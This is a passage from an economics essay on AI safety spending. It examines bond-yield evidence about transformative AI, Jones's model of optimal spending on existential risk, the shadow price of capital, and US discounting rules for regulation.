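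Interest rates have also moved a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. The natural rate of interest balances the supply of capital with the demand for it. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, finds that this rate fell by about 5 percentage points in advanced economies over half a century, mainly because of changes in supply. Market rates have recently risen sharply, but economists disagree about why, and even about whether some factors push rates up or down. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, Stephen Miran argued as a governor of the US Federal Reserve that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing the natural rate down strongly.

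The online post that became Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper gave two possible explanations for low real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years. Either transformative AI is unlikely in that time, or markets are radically underestimating how soon it will come, as some donors are betting.

Low yields are better evidence against confident forecasts of transformative AI than against modest probabilities of it. A 20-year bond that would yield 2 percent without transformative AI has to yield 5.2 percent if investors see a 50 percent chance that interest rates will jump to 30 percent after ten years, but only 2.5 percent if they see a 10 percent chance. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the twenty years would also add about half a point. Many other things can move yields that much, so yields might look much the same whether investors took a 10 percent risk of extinction seriously or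 ignored it, even though the case for safety spending would be very different.

Changes in yields around AI news may be more informative than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas Chow and colleagues would expect impressive models to raise them. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found a similar fall using only releases from 2023 and 2024, but also including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

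To check whether the falls were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that chance would produce falls as large as the real ones about 4 percent of the time over a period from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13 percent, too high to rule out chance. More than half the release dates are in 2025, so many of the periods overlap.

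The pattern is clearer when the releases are divided by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved. Yields fell significantly over both periods around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the 13 where it moved later. Investors therefore seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what the standard theory predicts.

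Taken at face value, the simple formula implies that each release made investors less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. With η at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because η multiplies g but not h. An extreme outcome can be extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, since a bond is worthless in both cases.

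These numbers are hard to believe as a description of what investors thought. If the effects of all 30 releases added up, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by almost 3 percentage points, but the whole ten-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, according to Chow and colleagues. The total effect may be smaller once other models are counted, because *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) finds that long-term yields move the other way after the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

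Good AI news could also lower yields by making government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author argue that Treasury holders are in effect betting on productivity growth, since faster growth would improve the government's finances. The evidence is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in the price of five-year insurance against a US government default, though the bonds that moved most reliably have maturities longer than five years.

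Another explanation is that most people cannot buy the assets that would benefit from AI. In Maresca's second model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, because workers who expect to lose their wages and have no access to risky investments put as much as they can into safe ones (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Shareholders earn over 20 percentage points more than the safe rate, up from 6 points before. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca as saying that his two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

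If the second model is right, capital could become very profitable without any earlier sign in the bond market. But part of the shareholders' return would compensate them for risk, so that return would not directly measure the opportunity cost of safety spending. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) looks at company spending instead of bonds. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, it finds that large American technology firms' investment in AI, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth but also great uncertainty about it.

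Both approaches measure expectations. For the economy as a whole, a return of 20 or 30 percent is still a forecast, and the opportunity cost of safety spending today depends on when such returns begin. If capital earned 3 percent a year for five years and 30 percent for the next five, a billion dollars invested now would grow to $4.3 billion, compared with $13.8 billion if it earned 30 percent for all ten years.

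## Must safety spending beat the return on capital?

If capital grows tenfold in ten years, a dollar spent on AI safety today seems to cost ten dollars later. The argument from forgone returns turns this into a test for safety spending:

1. If the money does not go to safety, someone will invest it.
2. The investment will grow at the return on capital, r_i.
3. The larger sum will do more good later than the original sum could do now.
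4. Safety spending is therefore worthwhile only if it also returns at least r_i.

Each of the first three steps can fail. Even when they all hold, the conclusion is easy to misapply. A dollar spent on safety must then produce ten dollars' worth of benefits in ten years, but by then staying alive will also be worth about ten times as many dollars.

### Whether the money would have grown

Whether someone would otherwise have invested the money depends on who pays. A sales tax mostly reduces consumption, but an AI company that moves engineers and computer chips from building models to testing them gives up investment almost dollar for dollar.

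The money also has to stay invested. If the government spends the returns as they arrive, its billion dollars will still be a billion after ten years instead of $13.8 billion.

In *Caring about the Distant Future*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2007) gives an example of how compound interest can mislead when this condition fails. At 7 percent, $1,000 stolen in 1850 would have grown to about $35 million by 2005. Few people think the thief's descendants owe the victim's descendants that much, because the victim's family probably wouldn't have become multimillionaires without the theft. Cowen also observes that politicians often look no further than the next election. A government that rejects a safety programme in order to keep the money invested may well spend it on something else a few years later.

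### What the returns can pay for

Even if the government leaves the money invested for ten years, the returns still have to do as much good as the safety programme would have done. The philosopher Derek Parfit explains why in his 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. He imagines a policy that may cause genetic deformities and a government that plans to pay each victim a fixed sum in compensation. Money for a victim born in twenty years has longer to grow, so the government can set aside less for it today. But if the government will never pay, perhaps because it cannot tell which deformities the policy caused, it makes no difference how cheap compensation would have been.

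About $72,500 invested today at 30 percent a year would grow to $1 million in ten years, which could compensate the owner of a factory destroyed by an AI accident at that time. The fund could also support the families of workers killed in the accident, but it could not compensate the workers themselves, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

Parfit's example of a benefit that nobody can reinvest is countryside that would be lost to an airport. People who enjoy the view next year benefit no more than people who enjoy it in twenty years. Cowen accepts the opportunity-cost argument for projects like dams and bus lines, where both costs and benefits are sums of money, but replies that nobody can invest wellbeing the way they invest dollars.

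An analyst who discounts lives at 30 percent a year has to treat one death next year as worse than ten deaths in ten years' time. Cowen quotes an earlier chapter in which he and Parfit ask the reader to imagine having to die of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert.

Their reply refutes the idea that later lives matter less because money earns interest, but the lost returns still count. If the billion dollars really would have grown to $13.8 billion and gone to people who could use it, those people lose that money when the government pays for research instead. Parfit accepts this and advises adding such losses to the costs directly instead of discounting everything that happens later. An analyst who follows this advice has to compare the money that future people lose with the safety they gain.

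### Saving and safety in one calculation

A model with two periods is enough for this comparison. Society divides today's income between consumption c_0, investment and safety spending x. Over the period, each unit of investment grows to R units. At the end of it, humanity dies out with probability p(x), which falls as safety spending rises. Survivors consume c_1, and V is all the wellbeing they have from then on. The discount factor β reduces the weight of later wellbeing to allow for pure time preference. Society wants the highest value of

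u(c_0) + β × (1 − p(x)) × V

where u(c_0) is the wellbeing from today's consumption. Let u'(c) stand for the wellbeing that one extra unit adds for people who consume c.

If society consumes one unit less and invests it, it loses u'(c_0) now. Later it gains R units, each worth u'(c_1), provided that humanity survives. It should keep investing until the loss and the gain are equal:

u'(c_0) = β × (1 − p) × R × u'(c_1)

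If society puts the unit into safety instead, it again loses u'(c_0), but now the probability of extinction falls by −p'(x), the effect of one more unit of spending. Society should keep adding to safety until

u'(c_0) = −p'(x) × β × V

The return R does not appear in this condition because investment and safety spending each have to make up for the consumption people give up today, but neither has to beat the other.

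R reappears in the comparison if the analyst measures everything in goods delivered at the end of the period. A unit spent on safety then costs R units, because it would have grown to R units if invested. The value of survival also changes, from βV/u'(c_0) in present goods to V/((1 − p) × u'(c_1)) in future goods. The saving condition makes the second value R times the first. Both sides of the comparison rise by the same factor, so the two tests always agree.

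This example assumes a return of about 26 percent a year, which makes R equal to 10 over a decade. Each person consumes $56,000 a year and values survival at 120 years of present consumption, or $6.72 million. Everyone gives up 1 percent of a year's consumption for safety. The required reduction in risk is the cost of this spending divided by the value of survival.

| How the analyst measures | Cost per person | Value of survival | Required cut in risk |
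|---|---|---|---|
| Both in present goods | $560 | $6.72 million | 0.0083 percentage points |
| Both in future goods | $5,600 | $67.2 million | 0.0083 percentage points |
| Cost in future goods, survival in present goods | $5,600 | $6.72 million | 0.083 percentage points |

The mistake is in the last row, which compounds the cost tenfold but keeps the value of survival at today's level. The benefit required from the safety programme is therefore ten times what it should be.

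This mistake is easy to make because government agencies publish the value of a life as a fixed dollar amount, about $10 million in the United States. An analyst who enters $10 million for a life saved in ten years and discounts it at 26 percent a year gets $1 million, which undervalues the life tenfold.

The tenfold rise in the price of survival follows from the same saving decisions that keep the return at 26 percent. If η is 2, and we ignore pure time preference and the small risk of extinction, people save enough that their consumption after a decade is about 3.2 times its starting level. An extra dollar then adds only a tenth as much wellbeing as it did at the start, so it takes ten times as many dollars to be worth as much as staying alive.

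The forgone-returns argument needs no such correction when the benefit is money or property. If the $560 goes towards preventing an accident that would destroy machinery in ten years, it should save at least $5,600 worth of machinery. Many safety programmes would protect both property and lives, so the analyst has to value the two separately.

Whether the two tests agree also depends on people saving the right amount. If a gap between r_i and r_c makes them save too little, the analyst has to multiply lost investment by the shadow price of capital.

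### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same condition for safety spending, but in an economy without investment. He first calculates that if an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies ten to twenty years away, spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how well the spending works.

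Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount. He also mentions an earlier model he developed with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, in which society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 percent of people.

How much to spend on AI depends on how the risk responds to money. Jones assumes that

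p(x) = p_0 × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−ax))

where x is now the share of GDP that goes to safety each year and p_0 is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and each additional dollar removes less than the one before. The number a measures how quickly the removable part shrinks.

To choose a, Jones asks what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety. With T years until the danger arrives, a = −T × ln(1 − ξ). His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, half of it removable. It also assumes that T is ten years and ξ is one half, which makes a equal to 6.93.

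He values survival at about 120 years of consumption. At $56,000 a year, $10 million is about 180 years' worth. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, which reduces the figure to 135, and discounting at 1 percent a year brings it to 122. With η at 2, the best level of spending satisfies

e^(ax) = a × φ × p_0 × 122 × (1 − x)²

The last factor appears because giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it. With the baseline numbers, the solution is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

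| Assumption | Baseline | Lower value | Share of GDP | Higher value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that is removable | 50% | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
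| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, because society has less risk left to remove after the first few percent of GDP.

All these figures count only people alive today. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, the baseline rises to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving great weight to the distant future.

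Sometimes the best amount is zero. In Jones's model this happens when, approximately,

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP is society's willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk. In the baseline it is half of 1 percent of 120 years, or 0.6 years of GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the spending were five times less effective, the left side would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing. Society should also spend nothing if only a tenth of the risk is removable, or if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

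Since nobody knows the right values, Jones runs 10 million simulations. He draws the risk from between 0 and 2 percent, the removable part from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the time available from 5 to 20 years. Every value in each range is equally likely. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of the simulations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent.

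Jones's January 2025 draft already had the 15.8 and 8.1 percent figures, but its conclusion was firmer. In January he wrote that even a selfish perspective implies that we should spend significant amounts, but by March he wrote only that it suggests we might. His policy message has stayed much the same. In an interview with Stanford's business school, he recommended spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

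### Ten years of benefits for one year of costs

The baseline result fails the test from the two-period example. In Jones's model, people consume everything they don't spend on safety, so spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption. If survival is worth 122 years of consumption, this spending must cut the risk by at least 1.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. It cuts the risk by a third of a point, and even eliminating the risk would not be enough, because the total is only one point.

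Jones's August 2025 slides give a simpler check. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than the roughly $85,000 per person it would cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he weighs this against lost consumption, because he measures the value of life in single years. This is why T appears in his rule for zero spending. Counting all ten years of cost removes T, and the baseline becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is less than 1. The exact equation gives 0.42, so the first dollar of safety spending brings benefits worth 42 cents. The best amount to spend at a 1 percent risk is then zero.

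This correction is an independent calculation that Jones does not make. He repeats the original results in his August slides, and in the abstract of his published chapter he still describes spending at least 1 percent of GDP as justifiable in most scenarios.

With a ten-year horizon, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's answers apply to risks ten times as high as he assumed. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP is best if the risk is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent is best if it is 5 percent. If the risk is below about 2.4 percent, society should spend nothing. If the model includes a future generation, spending about 5 percent of GDP is worthwhile even at a 1 percent risk. The correction would also lower the simulation averages.

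Jones chose 1 percent as a conservative figure. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. After the correction, the case for very large spending still holds at those estimates, but no longer for readers who think the risk is small.

It also depends on how much the first dollars achieve. Jones gives a second, simpler formula:

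x / (1 − x) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01. At 0.01, with a 1 percent risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, optimal spending is 1.8 percent of GDP. Counting ten years of spending instead of one lowers this to 0.18 percent, or about $56 billion a year. Optimal spending is above zero here because a constant elasticity makes the first few billion dollars extremely effective, whereas in the main model the first billion removes hardly more risk than the hundredth billion.

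Economists have little evidence for choosing between these assumptions. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari praises Jones for tackling the question without waiting for data, but points out that people could see both the deaths and the cost of preventing them in the pandemic, while it is less clear what spending on AI safety would buy. He suggests also comparing AI with climate change, whose risks are more predictable and on which America spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP. He also quotes critics of the survey, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who objects that many of its questions take the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

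The value of a life is also open to dispute. Joshua Gans reports in *i think we will be ok* that the economist Judith Chevalier inferred a value closer to $750,000 than to $10 million from what society spends on protection from asteroids. With that value and the corrected cost, the model's optimal spending is zero even at a 10 percent risk. But low spending on asteroids may show only that governments neglect rare disasters. In her published comment, *Existential AI risk* (2025), Chevalier describes Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, as seemingly incontrovertible.

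### What the model leaves out by having no capital

Jones takes income as given in his model. AI can make income grow quickly, but this growth requires no investment, and safety spending does not slow it. Every dollar spent on safety comes out of consumption. The return on capital therefore does not appear in his results, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that safety spending must beat it.

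The two-period calculation shows that if people save the right amount, Jones can leave R, the return on capital, out of the condition for safety spending, because both sides are in present goods. Applying R to only one side would give a very different answer. In the corrected model with a 10 percent risk and a 26 percent return, compounding each year's spending to the end of the decade multiplies the cost by 3.9 on average. If survival stays at its present price, the best level of spending falls from 15.8 percent of GDP to 0.9 percent.

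Capital would still change the results in other ways. A society that can cut investment to fund safety can shift some of the cost from today's consumption to later years, when people are richer. In Jones's model, each extra percent of GDP spent on safety hurts more than the last because consumption keeps shrinking. If consumption stayed the same and investment absorbed the whole cost, the best level of spending at a 10 percent risk would rise from 15.8 to 20.8 percent of GDP. That is an upper limit, because lower investment also makes the future somewhat poorer.

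High returns may instead lower the upper limit by encouraging people to save. Suppose people cut their consumption by a fifth to take advantage of a 26 percent return. With η at 2, each remaining dollar of consumption matters 56 percent more, so survival is worth about 78 years of their former consumption instead of 122. The upper limit falls from 20.8 to 14.4 percent. The extra saving would also make the future richer and survival more valuable, which would offset some of the fall. Jones leaves out most of that gain by keeping the value of a life at $10 million, whatever AI does for living standards.

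The return on capital can therefore affect how much safety is worth buying by changing what people consume now and later, but safety spending does not have to beat that return.

Safety measures may also reduce income directly. Lashkari notes that most proposals for lowering the risk would affect AI development itself, so it is hard to separate safety spending from how intensively society develops AI. If a safety rule delays a profitable AI system by a year, the main cost is the output lost that year, which does not appear in any safety budget. Jones's earlier model covers the choice between growth and risk, but the spending model takes the path of AI as given.

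Another limitation of Jones's model is that society decides only once how much to spend, then waits to see whether it survives. Lashkari would prefer a model in which people learn about the danger as they develop AI and can adjust their spending. In such a model, keeping money invested has the extra advantage of letting its owners decide later how to use it, but spending early may reveal how large the danger is while there is still time to respond.

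Chevalier points out that Jones does not explain who would do the spending. Research that prevents extinction protects everyone, including people in countries that pay nothing. Suppose the corrected model with a 10 percent risk describes the whole world. A country with a quarter of world income that acts alone and counts only the benefits to its own citizens should then spend about 1.5 percent of its GDP, compared with 15.8 percent if all countries contributed in proportion to GDP.

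AI companies face a similar problem. Jones compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would rather keep racing than leave the lead to a rival it considers less careful. One of his suggestions is to tax the specialised chips that run AI systems and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would fall mainly on AI investment, which may be the most profitable in the economy, so the cost of the tax would depend on the displaced capital that his model leaves out.

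## The shadow price of capital and how it is calculated

If a tax on AI chips leads a company to cancel a data centre, people lose the goods and services that the data centre would have helped produce later, but nobody has to consume less this year. The shadow price of capital (SPC) is the present value of those losses, discounted at the consumption rate, r_c, per dollar of cancelled investment. At an SPC of 1.1, cancelling $1 billion of investment is as bad as reducing consumption today by $1.1 billion.

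An analyst who knows the SPC needs only one discount rate, r_c. The analyst multiplies the costs that reduce investment and the benefits that people will invest by the SPC, then discounts all costs and benefits at r_c. The return on capital, r_i, matters only because it helps determine the SPC.

Broughel traces the method to the economists Stephen Marglin, David Bradford and Robert Lind, who published on it between 1963 and 1982. They valued a machine much as investors value a bond, by adding up everything it will pay, except that the payments are consumption instead of interest. Broughel also cites two articles by Martin Feldstein. The 1972 article supports keeping lost capital and time preference separate. In the 1970 article, Feldstein responded to Kenneth Arrow's argument that public projects lead to new private investment that makes up for the investment they displace. He showed that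 the new investment exactly offsets the displaced investment only in special circumstances.

In the simplest version of the method, an investment lasts forever and people consume all of its returns. One dollar then pays r_i every year, and discounting this stream at r_c gives an SPC of r_i/r_c. With r_i at 7 percent and r_c at 3 percent, the SPC is 2.33. In 2021, Qingran Li and William Pizer gave a general formula that accounts for machines wearing out and people saving part of what they earn. Newell and colleagues, a team that includes Pizer, derive it in a few steps.

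### Deriving the formula

Suppose a government pays for safety research with a dollar that people would otherwise have invested. Let μ be the share of capital that wears out each year and s the share of output that people save. In Newell and colleagues' central case, μ is 10 percent, s is 22 percent, r_i is 3.1 percent and r_c is 2 percent.

The dollar of capital would have produced r_i + μ, or 13.1 cents, in its first year. (The 3.1 cents are what remains after replacing worn-out equipment, so the 10 cents of depreciation have to be added back.) People would have saved 22 percent of this, or 2.9 cents, and consumed the rest:

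(1 − s)(r_i + μ) = 0.78 × 13.1 = 10.2 cents

A year later, the economy is no longer short of a whole dollar of capital. Ten cents of it would have worn out anyway, and people would have put back 2.9 cents from their savings. The shortfall in dollars is now

k = 1 − μ + s(r_i + μ) = 0.929

Lost consumption shrinks in proportion, to 9.5 cents in the second year, and keeps shrinking by the factor k every year after that. Discounting each year's loss at r_c and adding them up gives

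SPC = (1 − s)(r_i + μ) / (1 + r_c) × [1 + k/(1 + r_c) + (k/(1 + r_c))² + …]

Each term in the brackets is the previous one multiplied by k/(1 + r_c). If k is smaller than 1 + r_c, the terms add up to (1 + r_c)/(1 + r_c − k). Substituting this and writing out k produces the formula:

SPC = (1 − s)(r_i + μ) / (r_c + μ − s(r_i + μ))

In the central case this ratio is 0.1022/0.0912, or 1.12, which Newell and colleagues round to 1.1. The next table tracks the missing dollar over time.

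| Year | Capital missing at the start of the year | Consumption lost | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 10.2 cents | 10.0 cents |
| 2 | $0.93 | 9.5 cents | 9.1 cents |
| 10 | $0.51 | 5.3 cents | 4.3 cents |
| 30 | $0.12 | 1.2 cents | 0.7 cents |
| All years together | | $1.44 | $1.12 |

If k were larger than 1 + r_c, lost consumption would grow faster than discounting reduces it, and the sum would be infinite. Broughel warns that this can happen when an analyst chooses a very low r_c. In the central case, k is 0.929, far below the 1 + r_c value of 1.02.

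A little algebra turns the formula into a form that is easier to interpret:

SPC = 1 + (r_i − r_c) / (r_c + μ − s(r_i + μ))

The numerator is the wedge between the two rates, here 1.1 percentage points. The denominator, 9.1 percentage points, is the rate at which the loss fades from discounting, depreciation and new saving combined. If the two rates are equal, the SPC is exactly 1, however high the return on capital. A dollar taken from investment then costs society as much as a dollar taken from consumption, which is why the return canceled out of the two-period calculation for safety spending.

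Lowering the saving rate from 22 to 17 percent reduces the central estimate of the SPC only from 1.12 to 1.11. Depreciation matters more, because capital that wears out slowly leaves a longer-lasting gap. Lowering the depreciation rate from 10 to 5 percent a year raises the SPC to 1.21.

The simple ratio r_i/r_c gives the correct shadow price of capital (SPC) when saving exactly replaces the capital that wears out. With r_i at 7 percent and r_c at 3 percent, the ratio is 2.33, but people would have to save 59 percent of the income from the extra capital for that to be the correct SPC. At the American average saving rate of 22 percent, the SPC is 1.43.

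Using the national average for s may still be a mistake, since people who own a lot of capital may save more of their income than others. If they save half of it, the SPC rises to 1.20 in the central case and to 1.89 at the 7 and 3 percent rates. The saving rate therefore matters much more when the wedge is large.

### Why the 7 percent return includes too much

The wedge has more influence on the SPC than any other part of the formula. These are some of Newell and colleagues' estimates, all with s at 22 percent and μ at 10 percent:

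| r_c | r_i | Tax rate that would explain the gap | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 30% | 1.09 |
| 2% | 3.1% | 35% | 1.12 |
| 2% | 3.3% | 40% | 1.15 |
| 2% | 7% | 71% | 1.60 |
| 3% | 4.6% | 35% | 1.16 |
| 3% | 7% | 57% | 1.43 |

Business capital in the United States has returned about 7 percent before tax, averaging 7.4 percent from 1947 to 2021 and 6.7 percent over the last thirty of those years.

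Newell and colleagues leave out the part of this return that compensated investors for risk because their 2 percent for r_c is the rate on nearly riskless assets such as government bonds. Shares pay more on average, but they can lose half their value in a recession. If the extra return is just enough to make up for that risk, an investor who moves another dollar from bonds to shares is no better off. An analyst who discounts a risky 7 percent return at a safe 2 percent rate counts the whole extra return as a gain to society. The analyst would then overstate how much society loses when safety spending displaces the investment.

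In a 2022 brief, Newell and colleagues recommended an SPC of 1.2 and allowed for values as high as 1.6. The 1.6 came from using the full 7 percent return with an r_c of 2 percent, and they warned that this ignored risk. By 2023 they considered only 1.1 to 1.2 reasonable.

They get their narrow range by assuming that taxes cause the whole wedge. They doubt that the costs of buying and selling assets add much to it in modern financial markets. If many households have no access to profitable investments, the wedge is wider than taxes alone would make it, and the SPC is higher.

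### When discounting at the return on capital works

The SPC and the return on capital can be used to judge the same project, and sometimes they agree. Newell and colleagues describe a policy that permanently removes one dollar of capital and pays consumers an amount B every year forever. If the capital would have paid r_i every year forever, the net benefit by the SPC method is

B/r_c − r_i/r_c

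Discounting the benefits at r_i and subtracting the dollar of cost gives

B/r_i − 1

Both results are positive only if B is greater than r_i. The two methods agree here because the project and the lost investment pay out in the same pattern, and because only the costs affect investment.

The two methods disagree about the earlier example, in which a dollar of capital buys $100 of benefits in a century. The policy fails at a discount rate of 7 percent, but with an SPC of 2.33 it passes with $2.87 to spare. Accounting for saving and depreciation lowers the SPC to 1.43 and raises the margin to $3.77. At those rates of saving and depreciation, the shortfall in capital shrinks by about 6 percent a year, to less than a fifth of a cent after a century. Defending the 7 percent rate on the grounds that the dollar would have grown to $868 assumes that people reinvest far more than they do on average.

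An analyst who wants a single rate can calculate one that gives the same verdict as the SPC. If all of the cost displaces capital and people consume the benefit in year T, the policy breaks even when the benefit is SPC × (1 + r_c)^T for each dollar spent. The equivalent single rate, r*, is the rate at which one dollar would grow to that amount:

r* = (1 + r_c) × SPC^(1/T) − 1

| Years until the benefit | r_c 2%, SPC 1.12 | r_c 3%, SPC 1.43 | r_c 3%, SPC 2.33 |
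|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% | 47.3% | 140% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The rate falls towards r_c because displacing capital raises the cost only once, by the factor SPC, and a longer wait spreads this increase over more years. Newell and colleagues give the 40-year and 100-year figures in the last column. The other figures in the table come from applying the same formula to other cases.

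The implied discount rate is surprisingly high for benefits that arrive soon. Broughel gives the example of a regulation that costs $1 million of investment and brings a benefit next year. With an SPC of 1.43 and r_c at 3 percent, the benefit has to be $1.47 million, because the capital would have gone on producing after that year. Discounting at 7 percent requires a benefit of only $1.07 million, because it treats people as if they would have cashed in the investment after a year and spent the money.

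In the first two columns, r* is close to r_i for benefits about ten years away, so discounting at r_i would value a project with a ten-year horizon roughly correctly. It overvalues projects whose benefits arrive sooner and undervalues those whose benefits arrive later.

### Applying the SPC when the displaced share is unknown

Most projects displace some consumption and some investment. If a share α of the cost falls on investment, the adjusted cost is

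α × SPC × cost + (1 − α) × cost

The same calculation applies to benefits. For example, protecting coastal buildings from floods preserves capital directly, and people who live longer may save and invest more. When the shares are unknown, Newell and colleagues suggest setting α to the saving rate of 22 percent for both costs and benefits. They then check the two extremes, where either all the costs and none of the benefits fall on investment, or the reverse.

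They apply this to the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 American rule to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency expected the rule to cost $8.4 billion in 2030 and bring benefits of $34 to $54 billion, a net gain of $25.6 to $45.6 billion. With an SPC of 1.1, the net gain is $26.2 to $46.6 billion if 22 percent of both costs and benefits fall on investment. It is $24.8 to $44.8 billion if all of the costs but none of the benefits fall on investment, and $29 to $51 billion if all of the benefits but none of the costs do.

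Discounting at 7 percent changes the result far more than applying an SPC does. Even an SPC of 1.4 applied to all the costs would lower the net gain by only $3.4 billion, while discounting at 7 percent reduces the rule's climate benefits from $20 billion to about $2 billion, because much of the damage the rule prevents lies in the distant future. The health benefits of cleaner air come much sooner, so switching to 7 percent changes them by only $1 to $3 billion.

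### American rules since 2003

Since 2004, with one interruption, the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular No. A-4, Regulatory Analysis* (2003) has told American agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of regulations at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The circular calls the shadow price of capital the "analytically preferred" method. But according to Broughel, it warns that shadow prices for the United States are not well established and asks agencies to consult the Office before using them, which they rarely do.

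Running both rates can give a range that does not contain the right answer. At an SPC of 1.43, the correct equivalent single rate for a benefit five years away is 10.6 percent, well above both official rates. This supports Broughel, who rejects the assumption in the Environmental Protection Agency's 2010 guidelines that results from the SPC would usually lie between those from the two discount rates.

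The April 2023 draft of Circular A-4 replaced the 7 percent rate with the SPC and set r_c at 1.7 percent, the thirty-year average real return on ten-year government bonds. It proposed two values for the SPC, 1.0 and 1.2. Agencies that could not estimate how much of a rule's effects fell on investment would test the two extremes that Newell and colleagues suggest. The final version in November raised the default r_c to 2 percent, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

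The new circular had little time to influence regulation. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulatory Matters* page. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Office to restore the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Economists still disagree about whether that version needed replacing. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) supports an update with some reservations. It is a revised form of the comments Cordes wrote as one of the draft's eight peer reviewers.

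Agencies must now again use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent when they weigh a regulation's costs against its benefits. Executive Order 14192 separately requires them to offset the cost of new rules by cutting old ones, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* uses only the 7 percent rate to calculate those offsets. At that rate, a one-time saving of $200 million counts as $14 million a year forever. It would therefore take about 14 such savings to offset a permanent rule that cost $200 million a year, such as a testing requirement for AI companies.

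The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs argues that the choice of rate matters less here than in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because savings are as likely to come before costs as after them. But the rate also determines how temporary savings compare with permanent costs. At 3 percent, offsetting the same rule would take 33 one-time savings instead of 14.

The 1992 guidance that Vought reinstated covers programmes that the government funds itself, and it sets its own 7 percent rate. The Office of Management and Budget updates some of the guidance's other rates every year, most recently in *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), but those rates are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy equipment, not for cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

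### Objections to the shadow price

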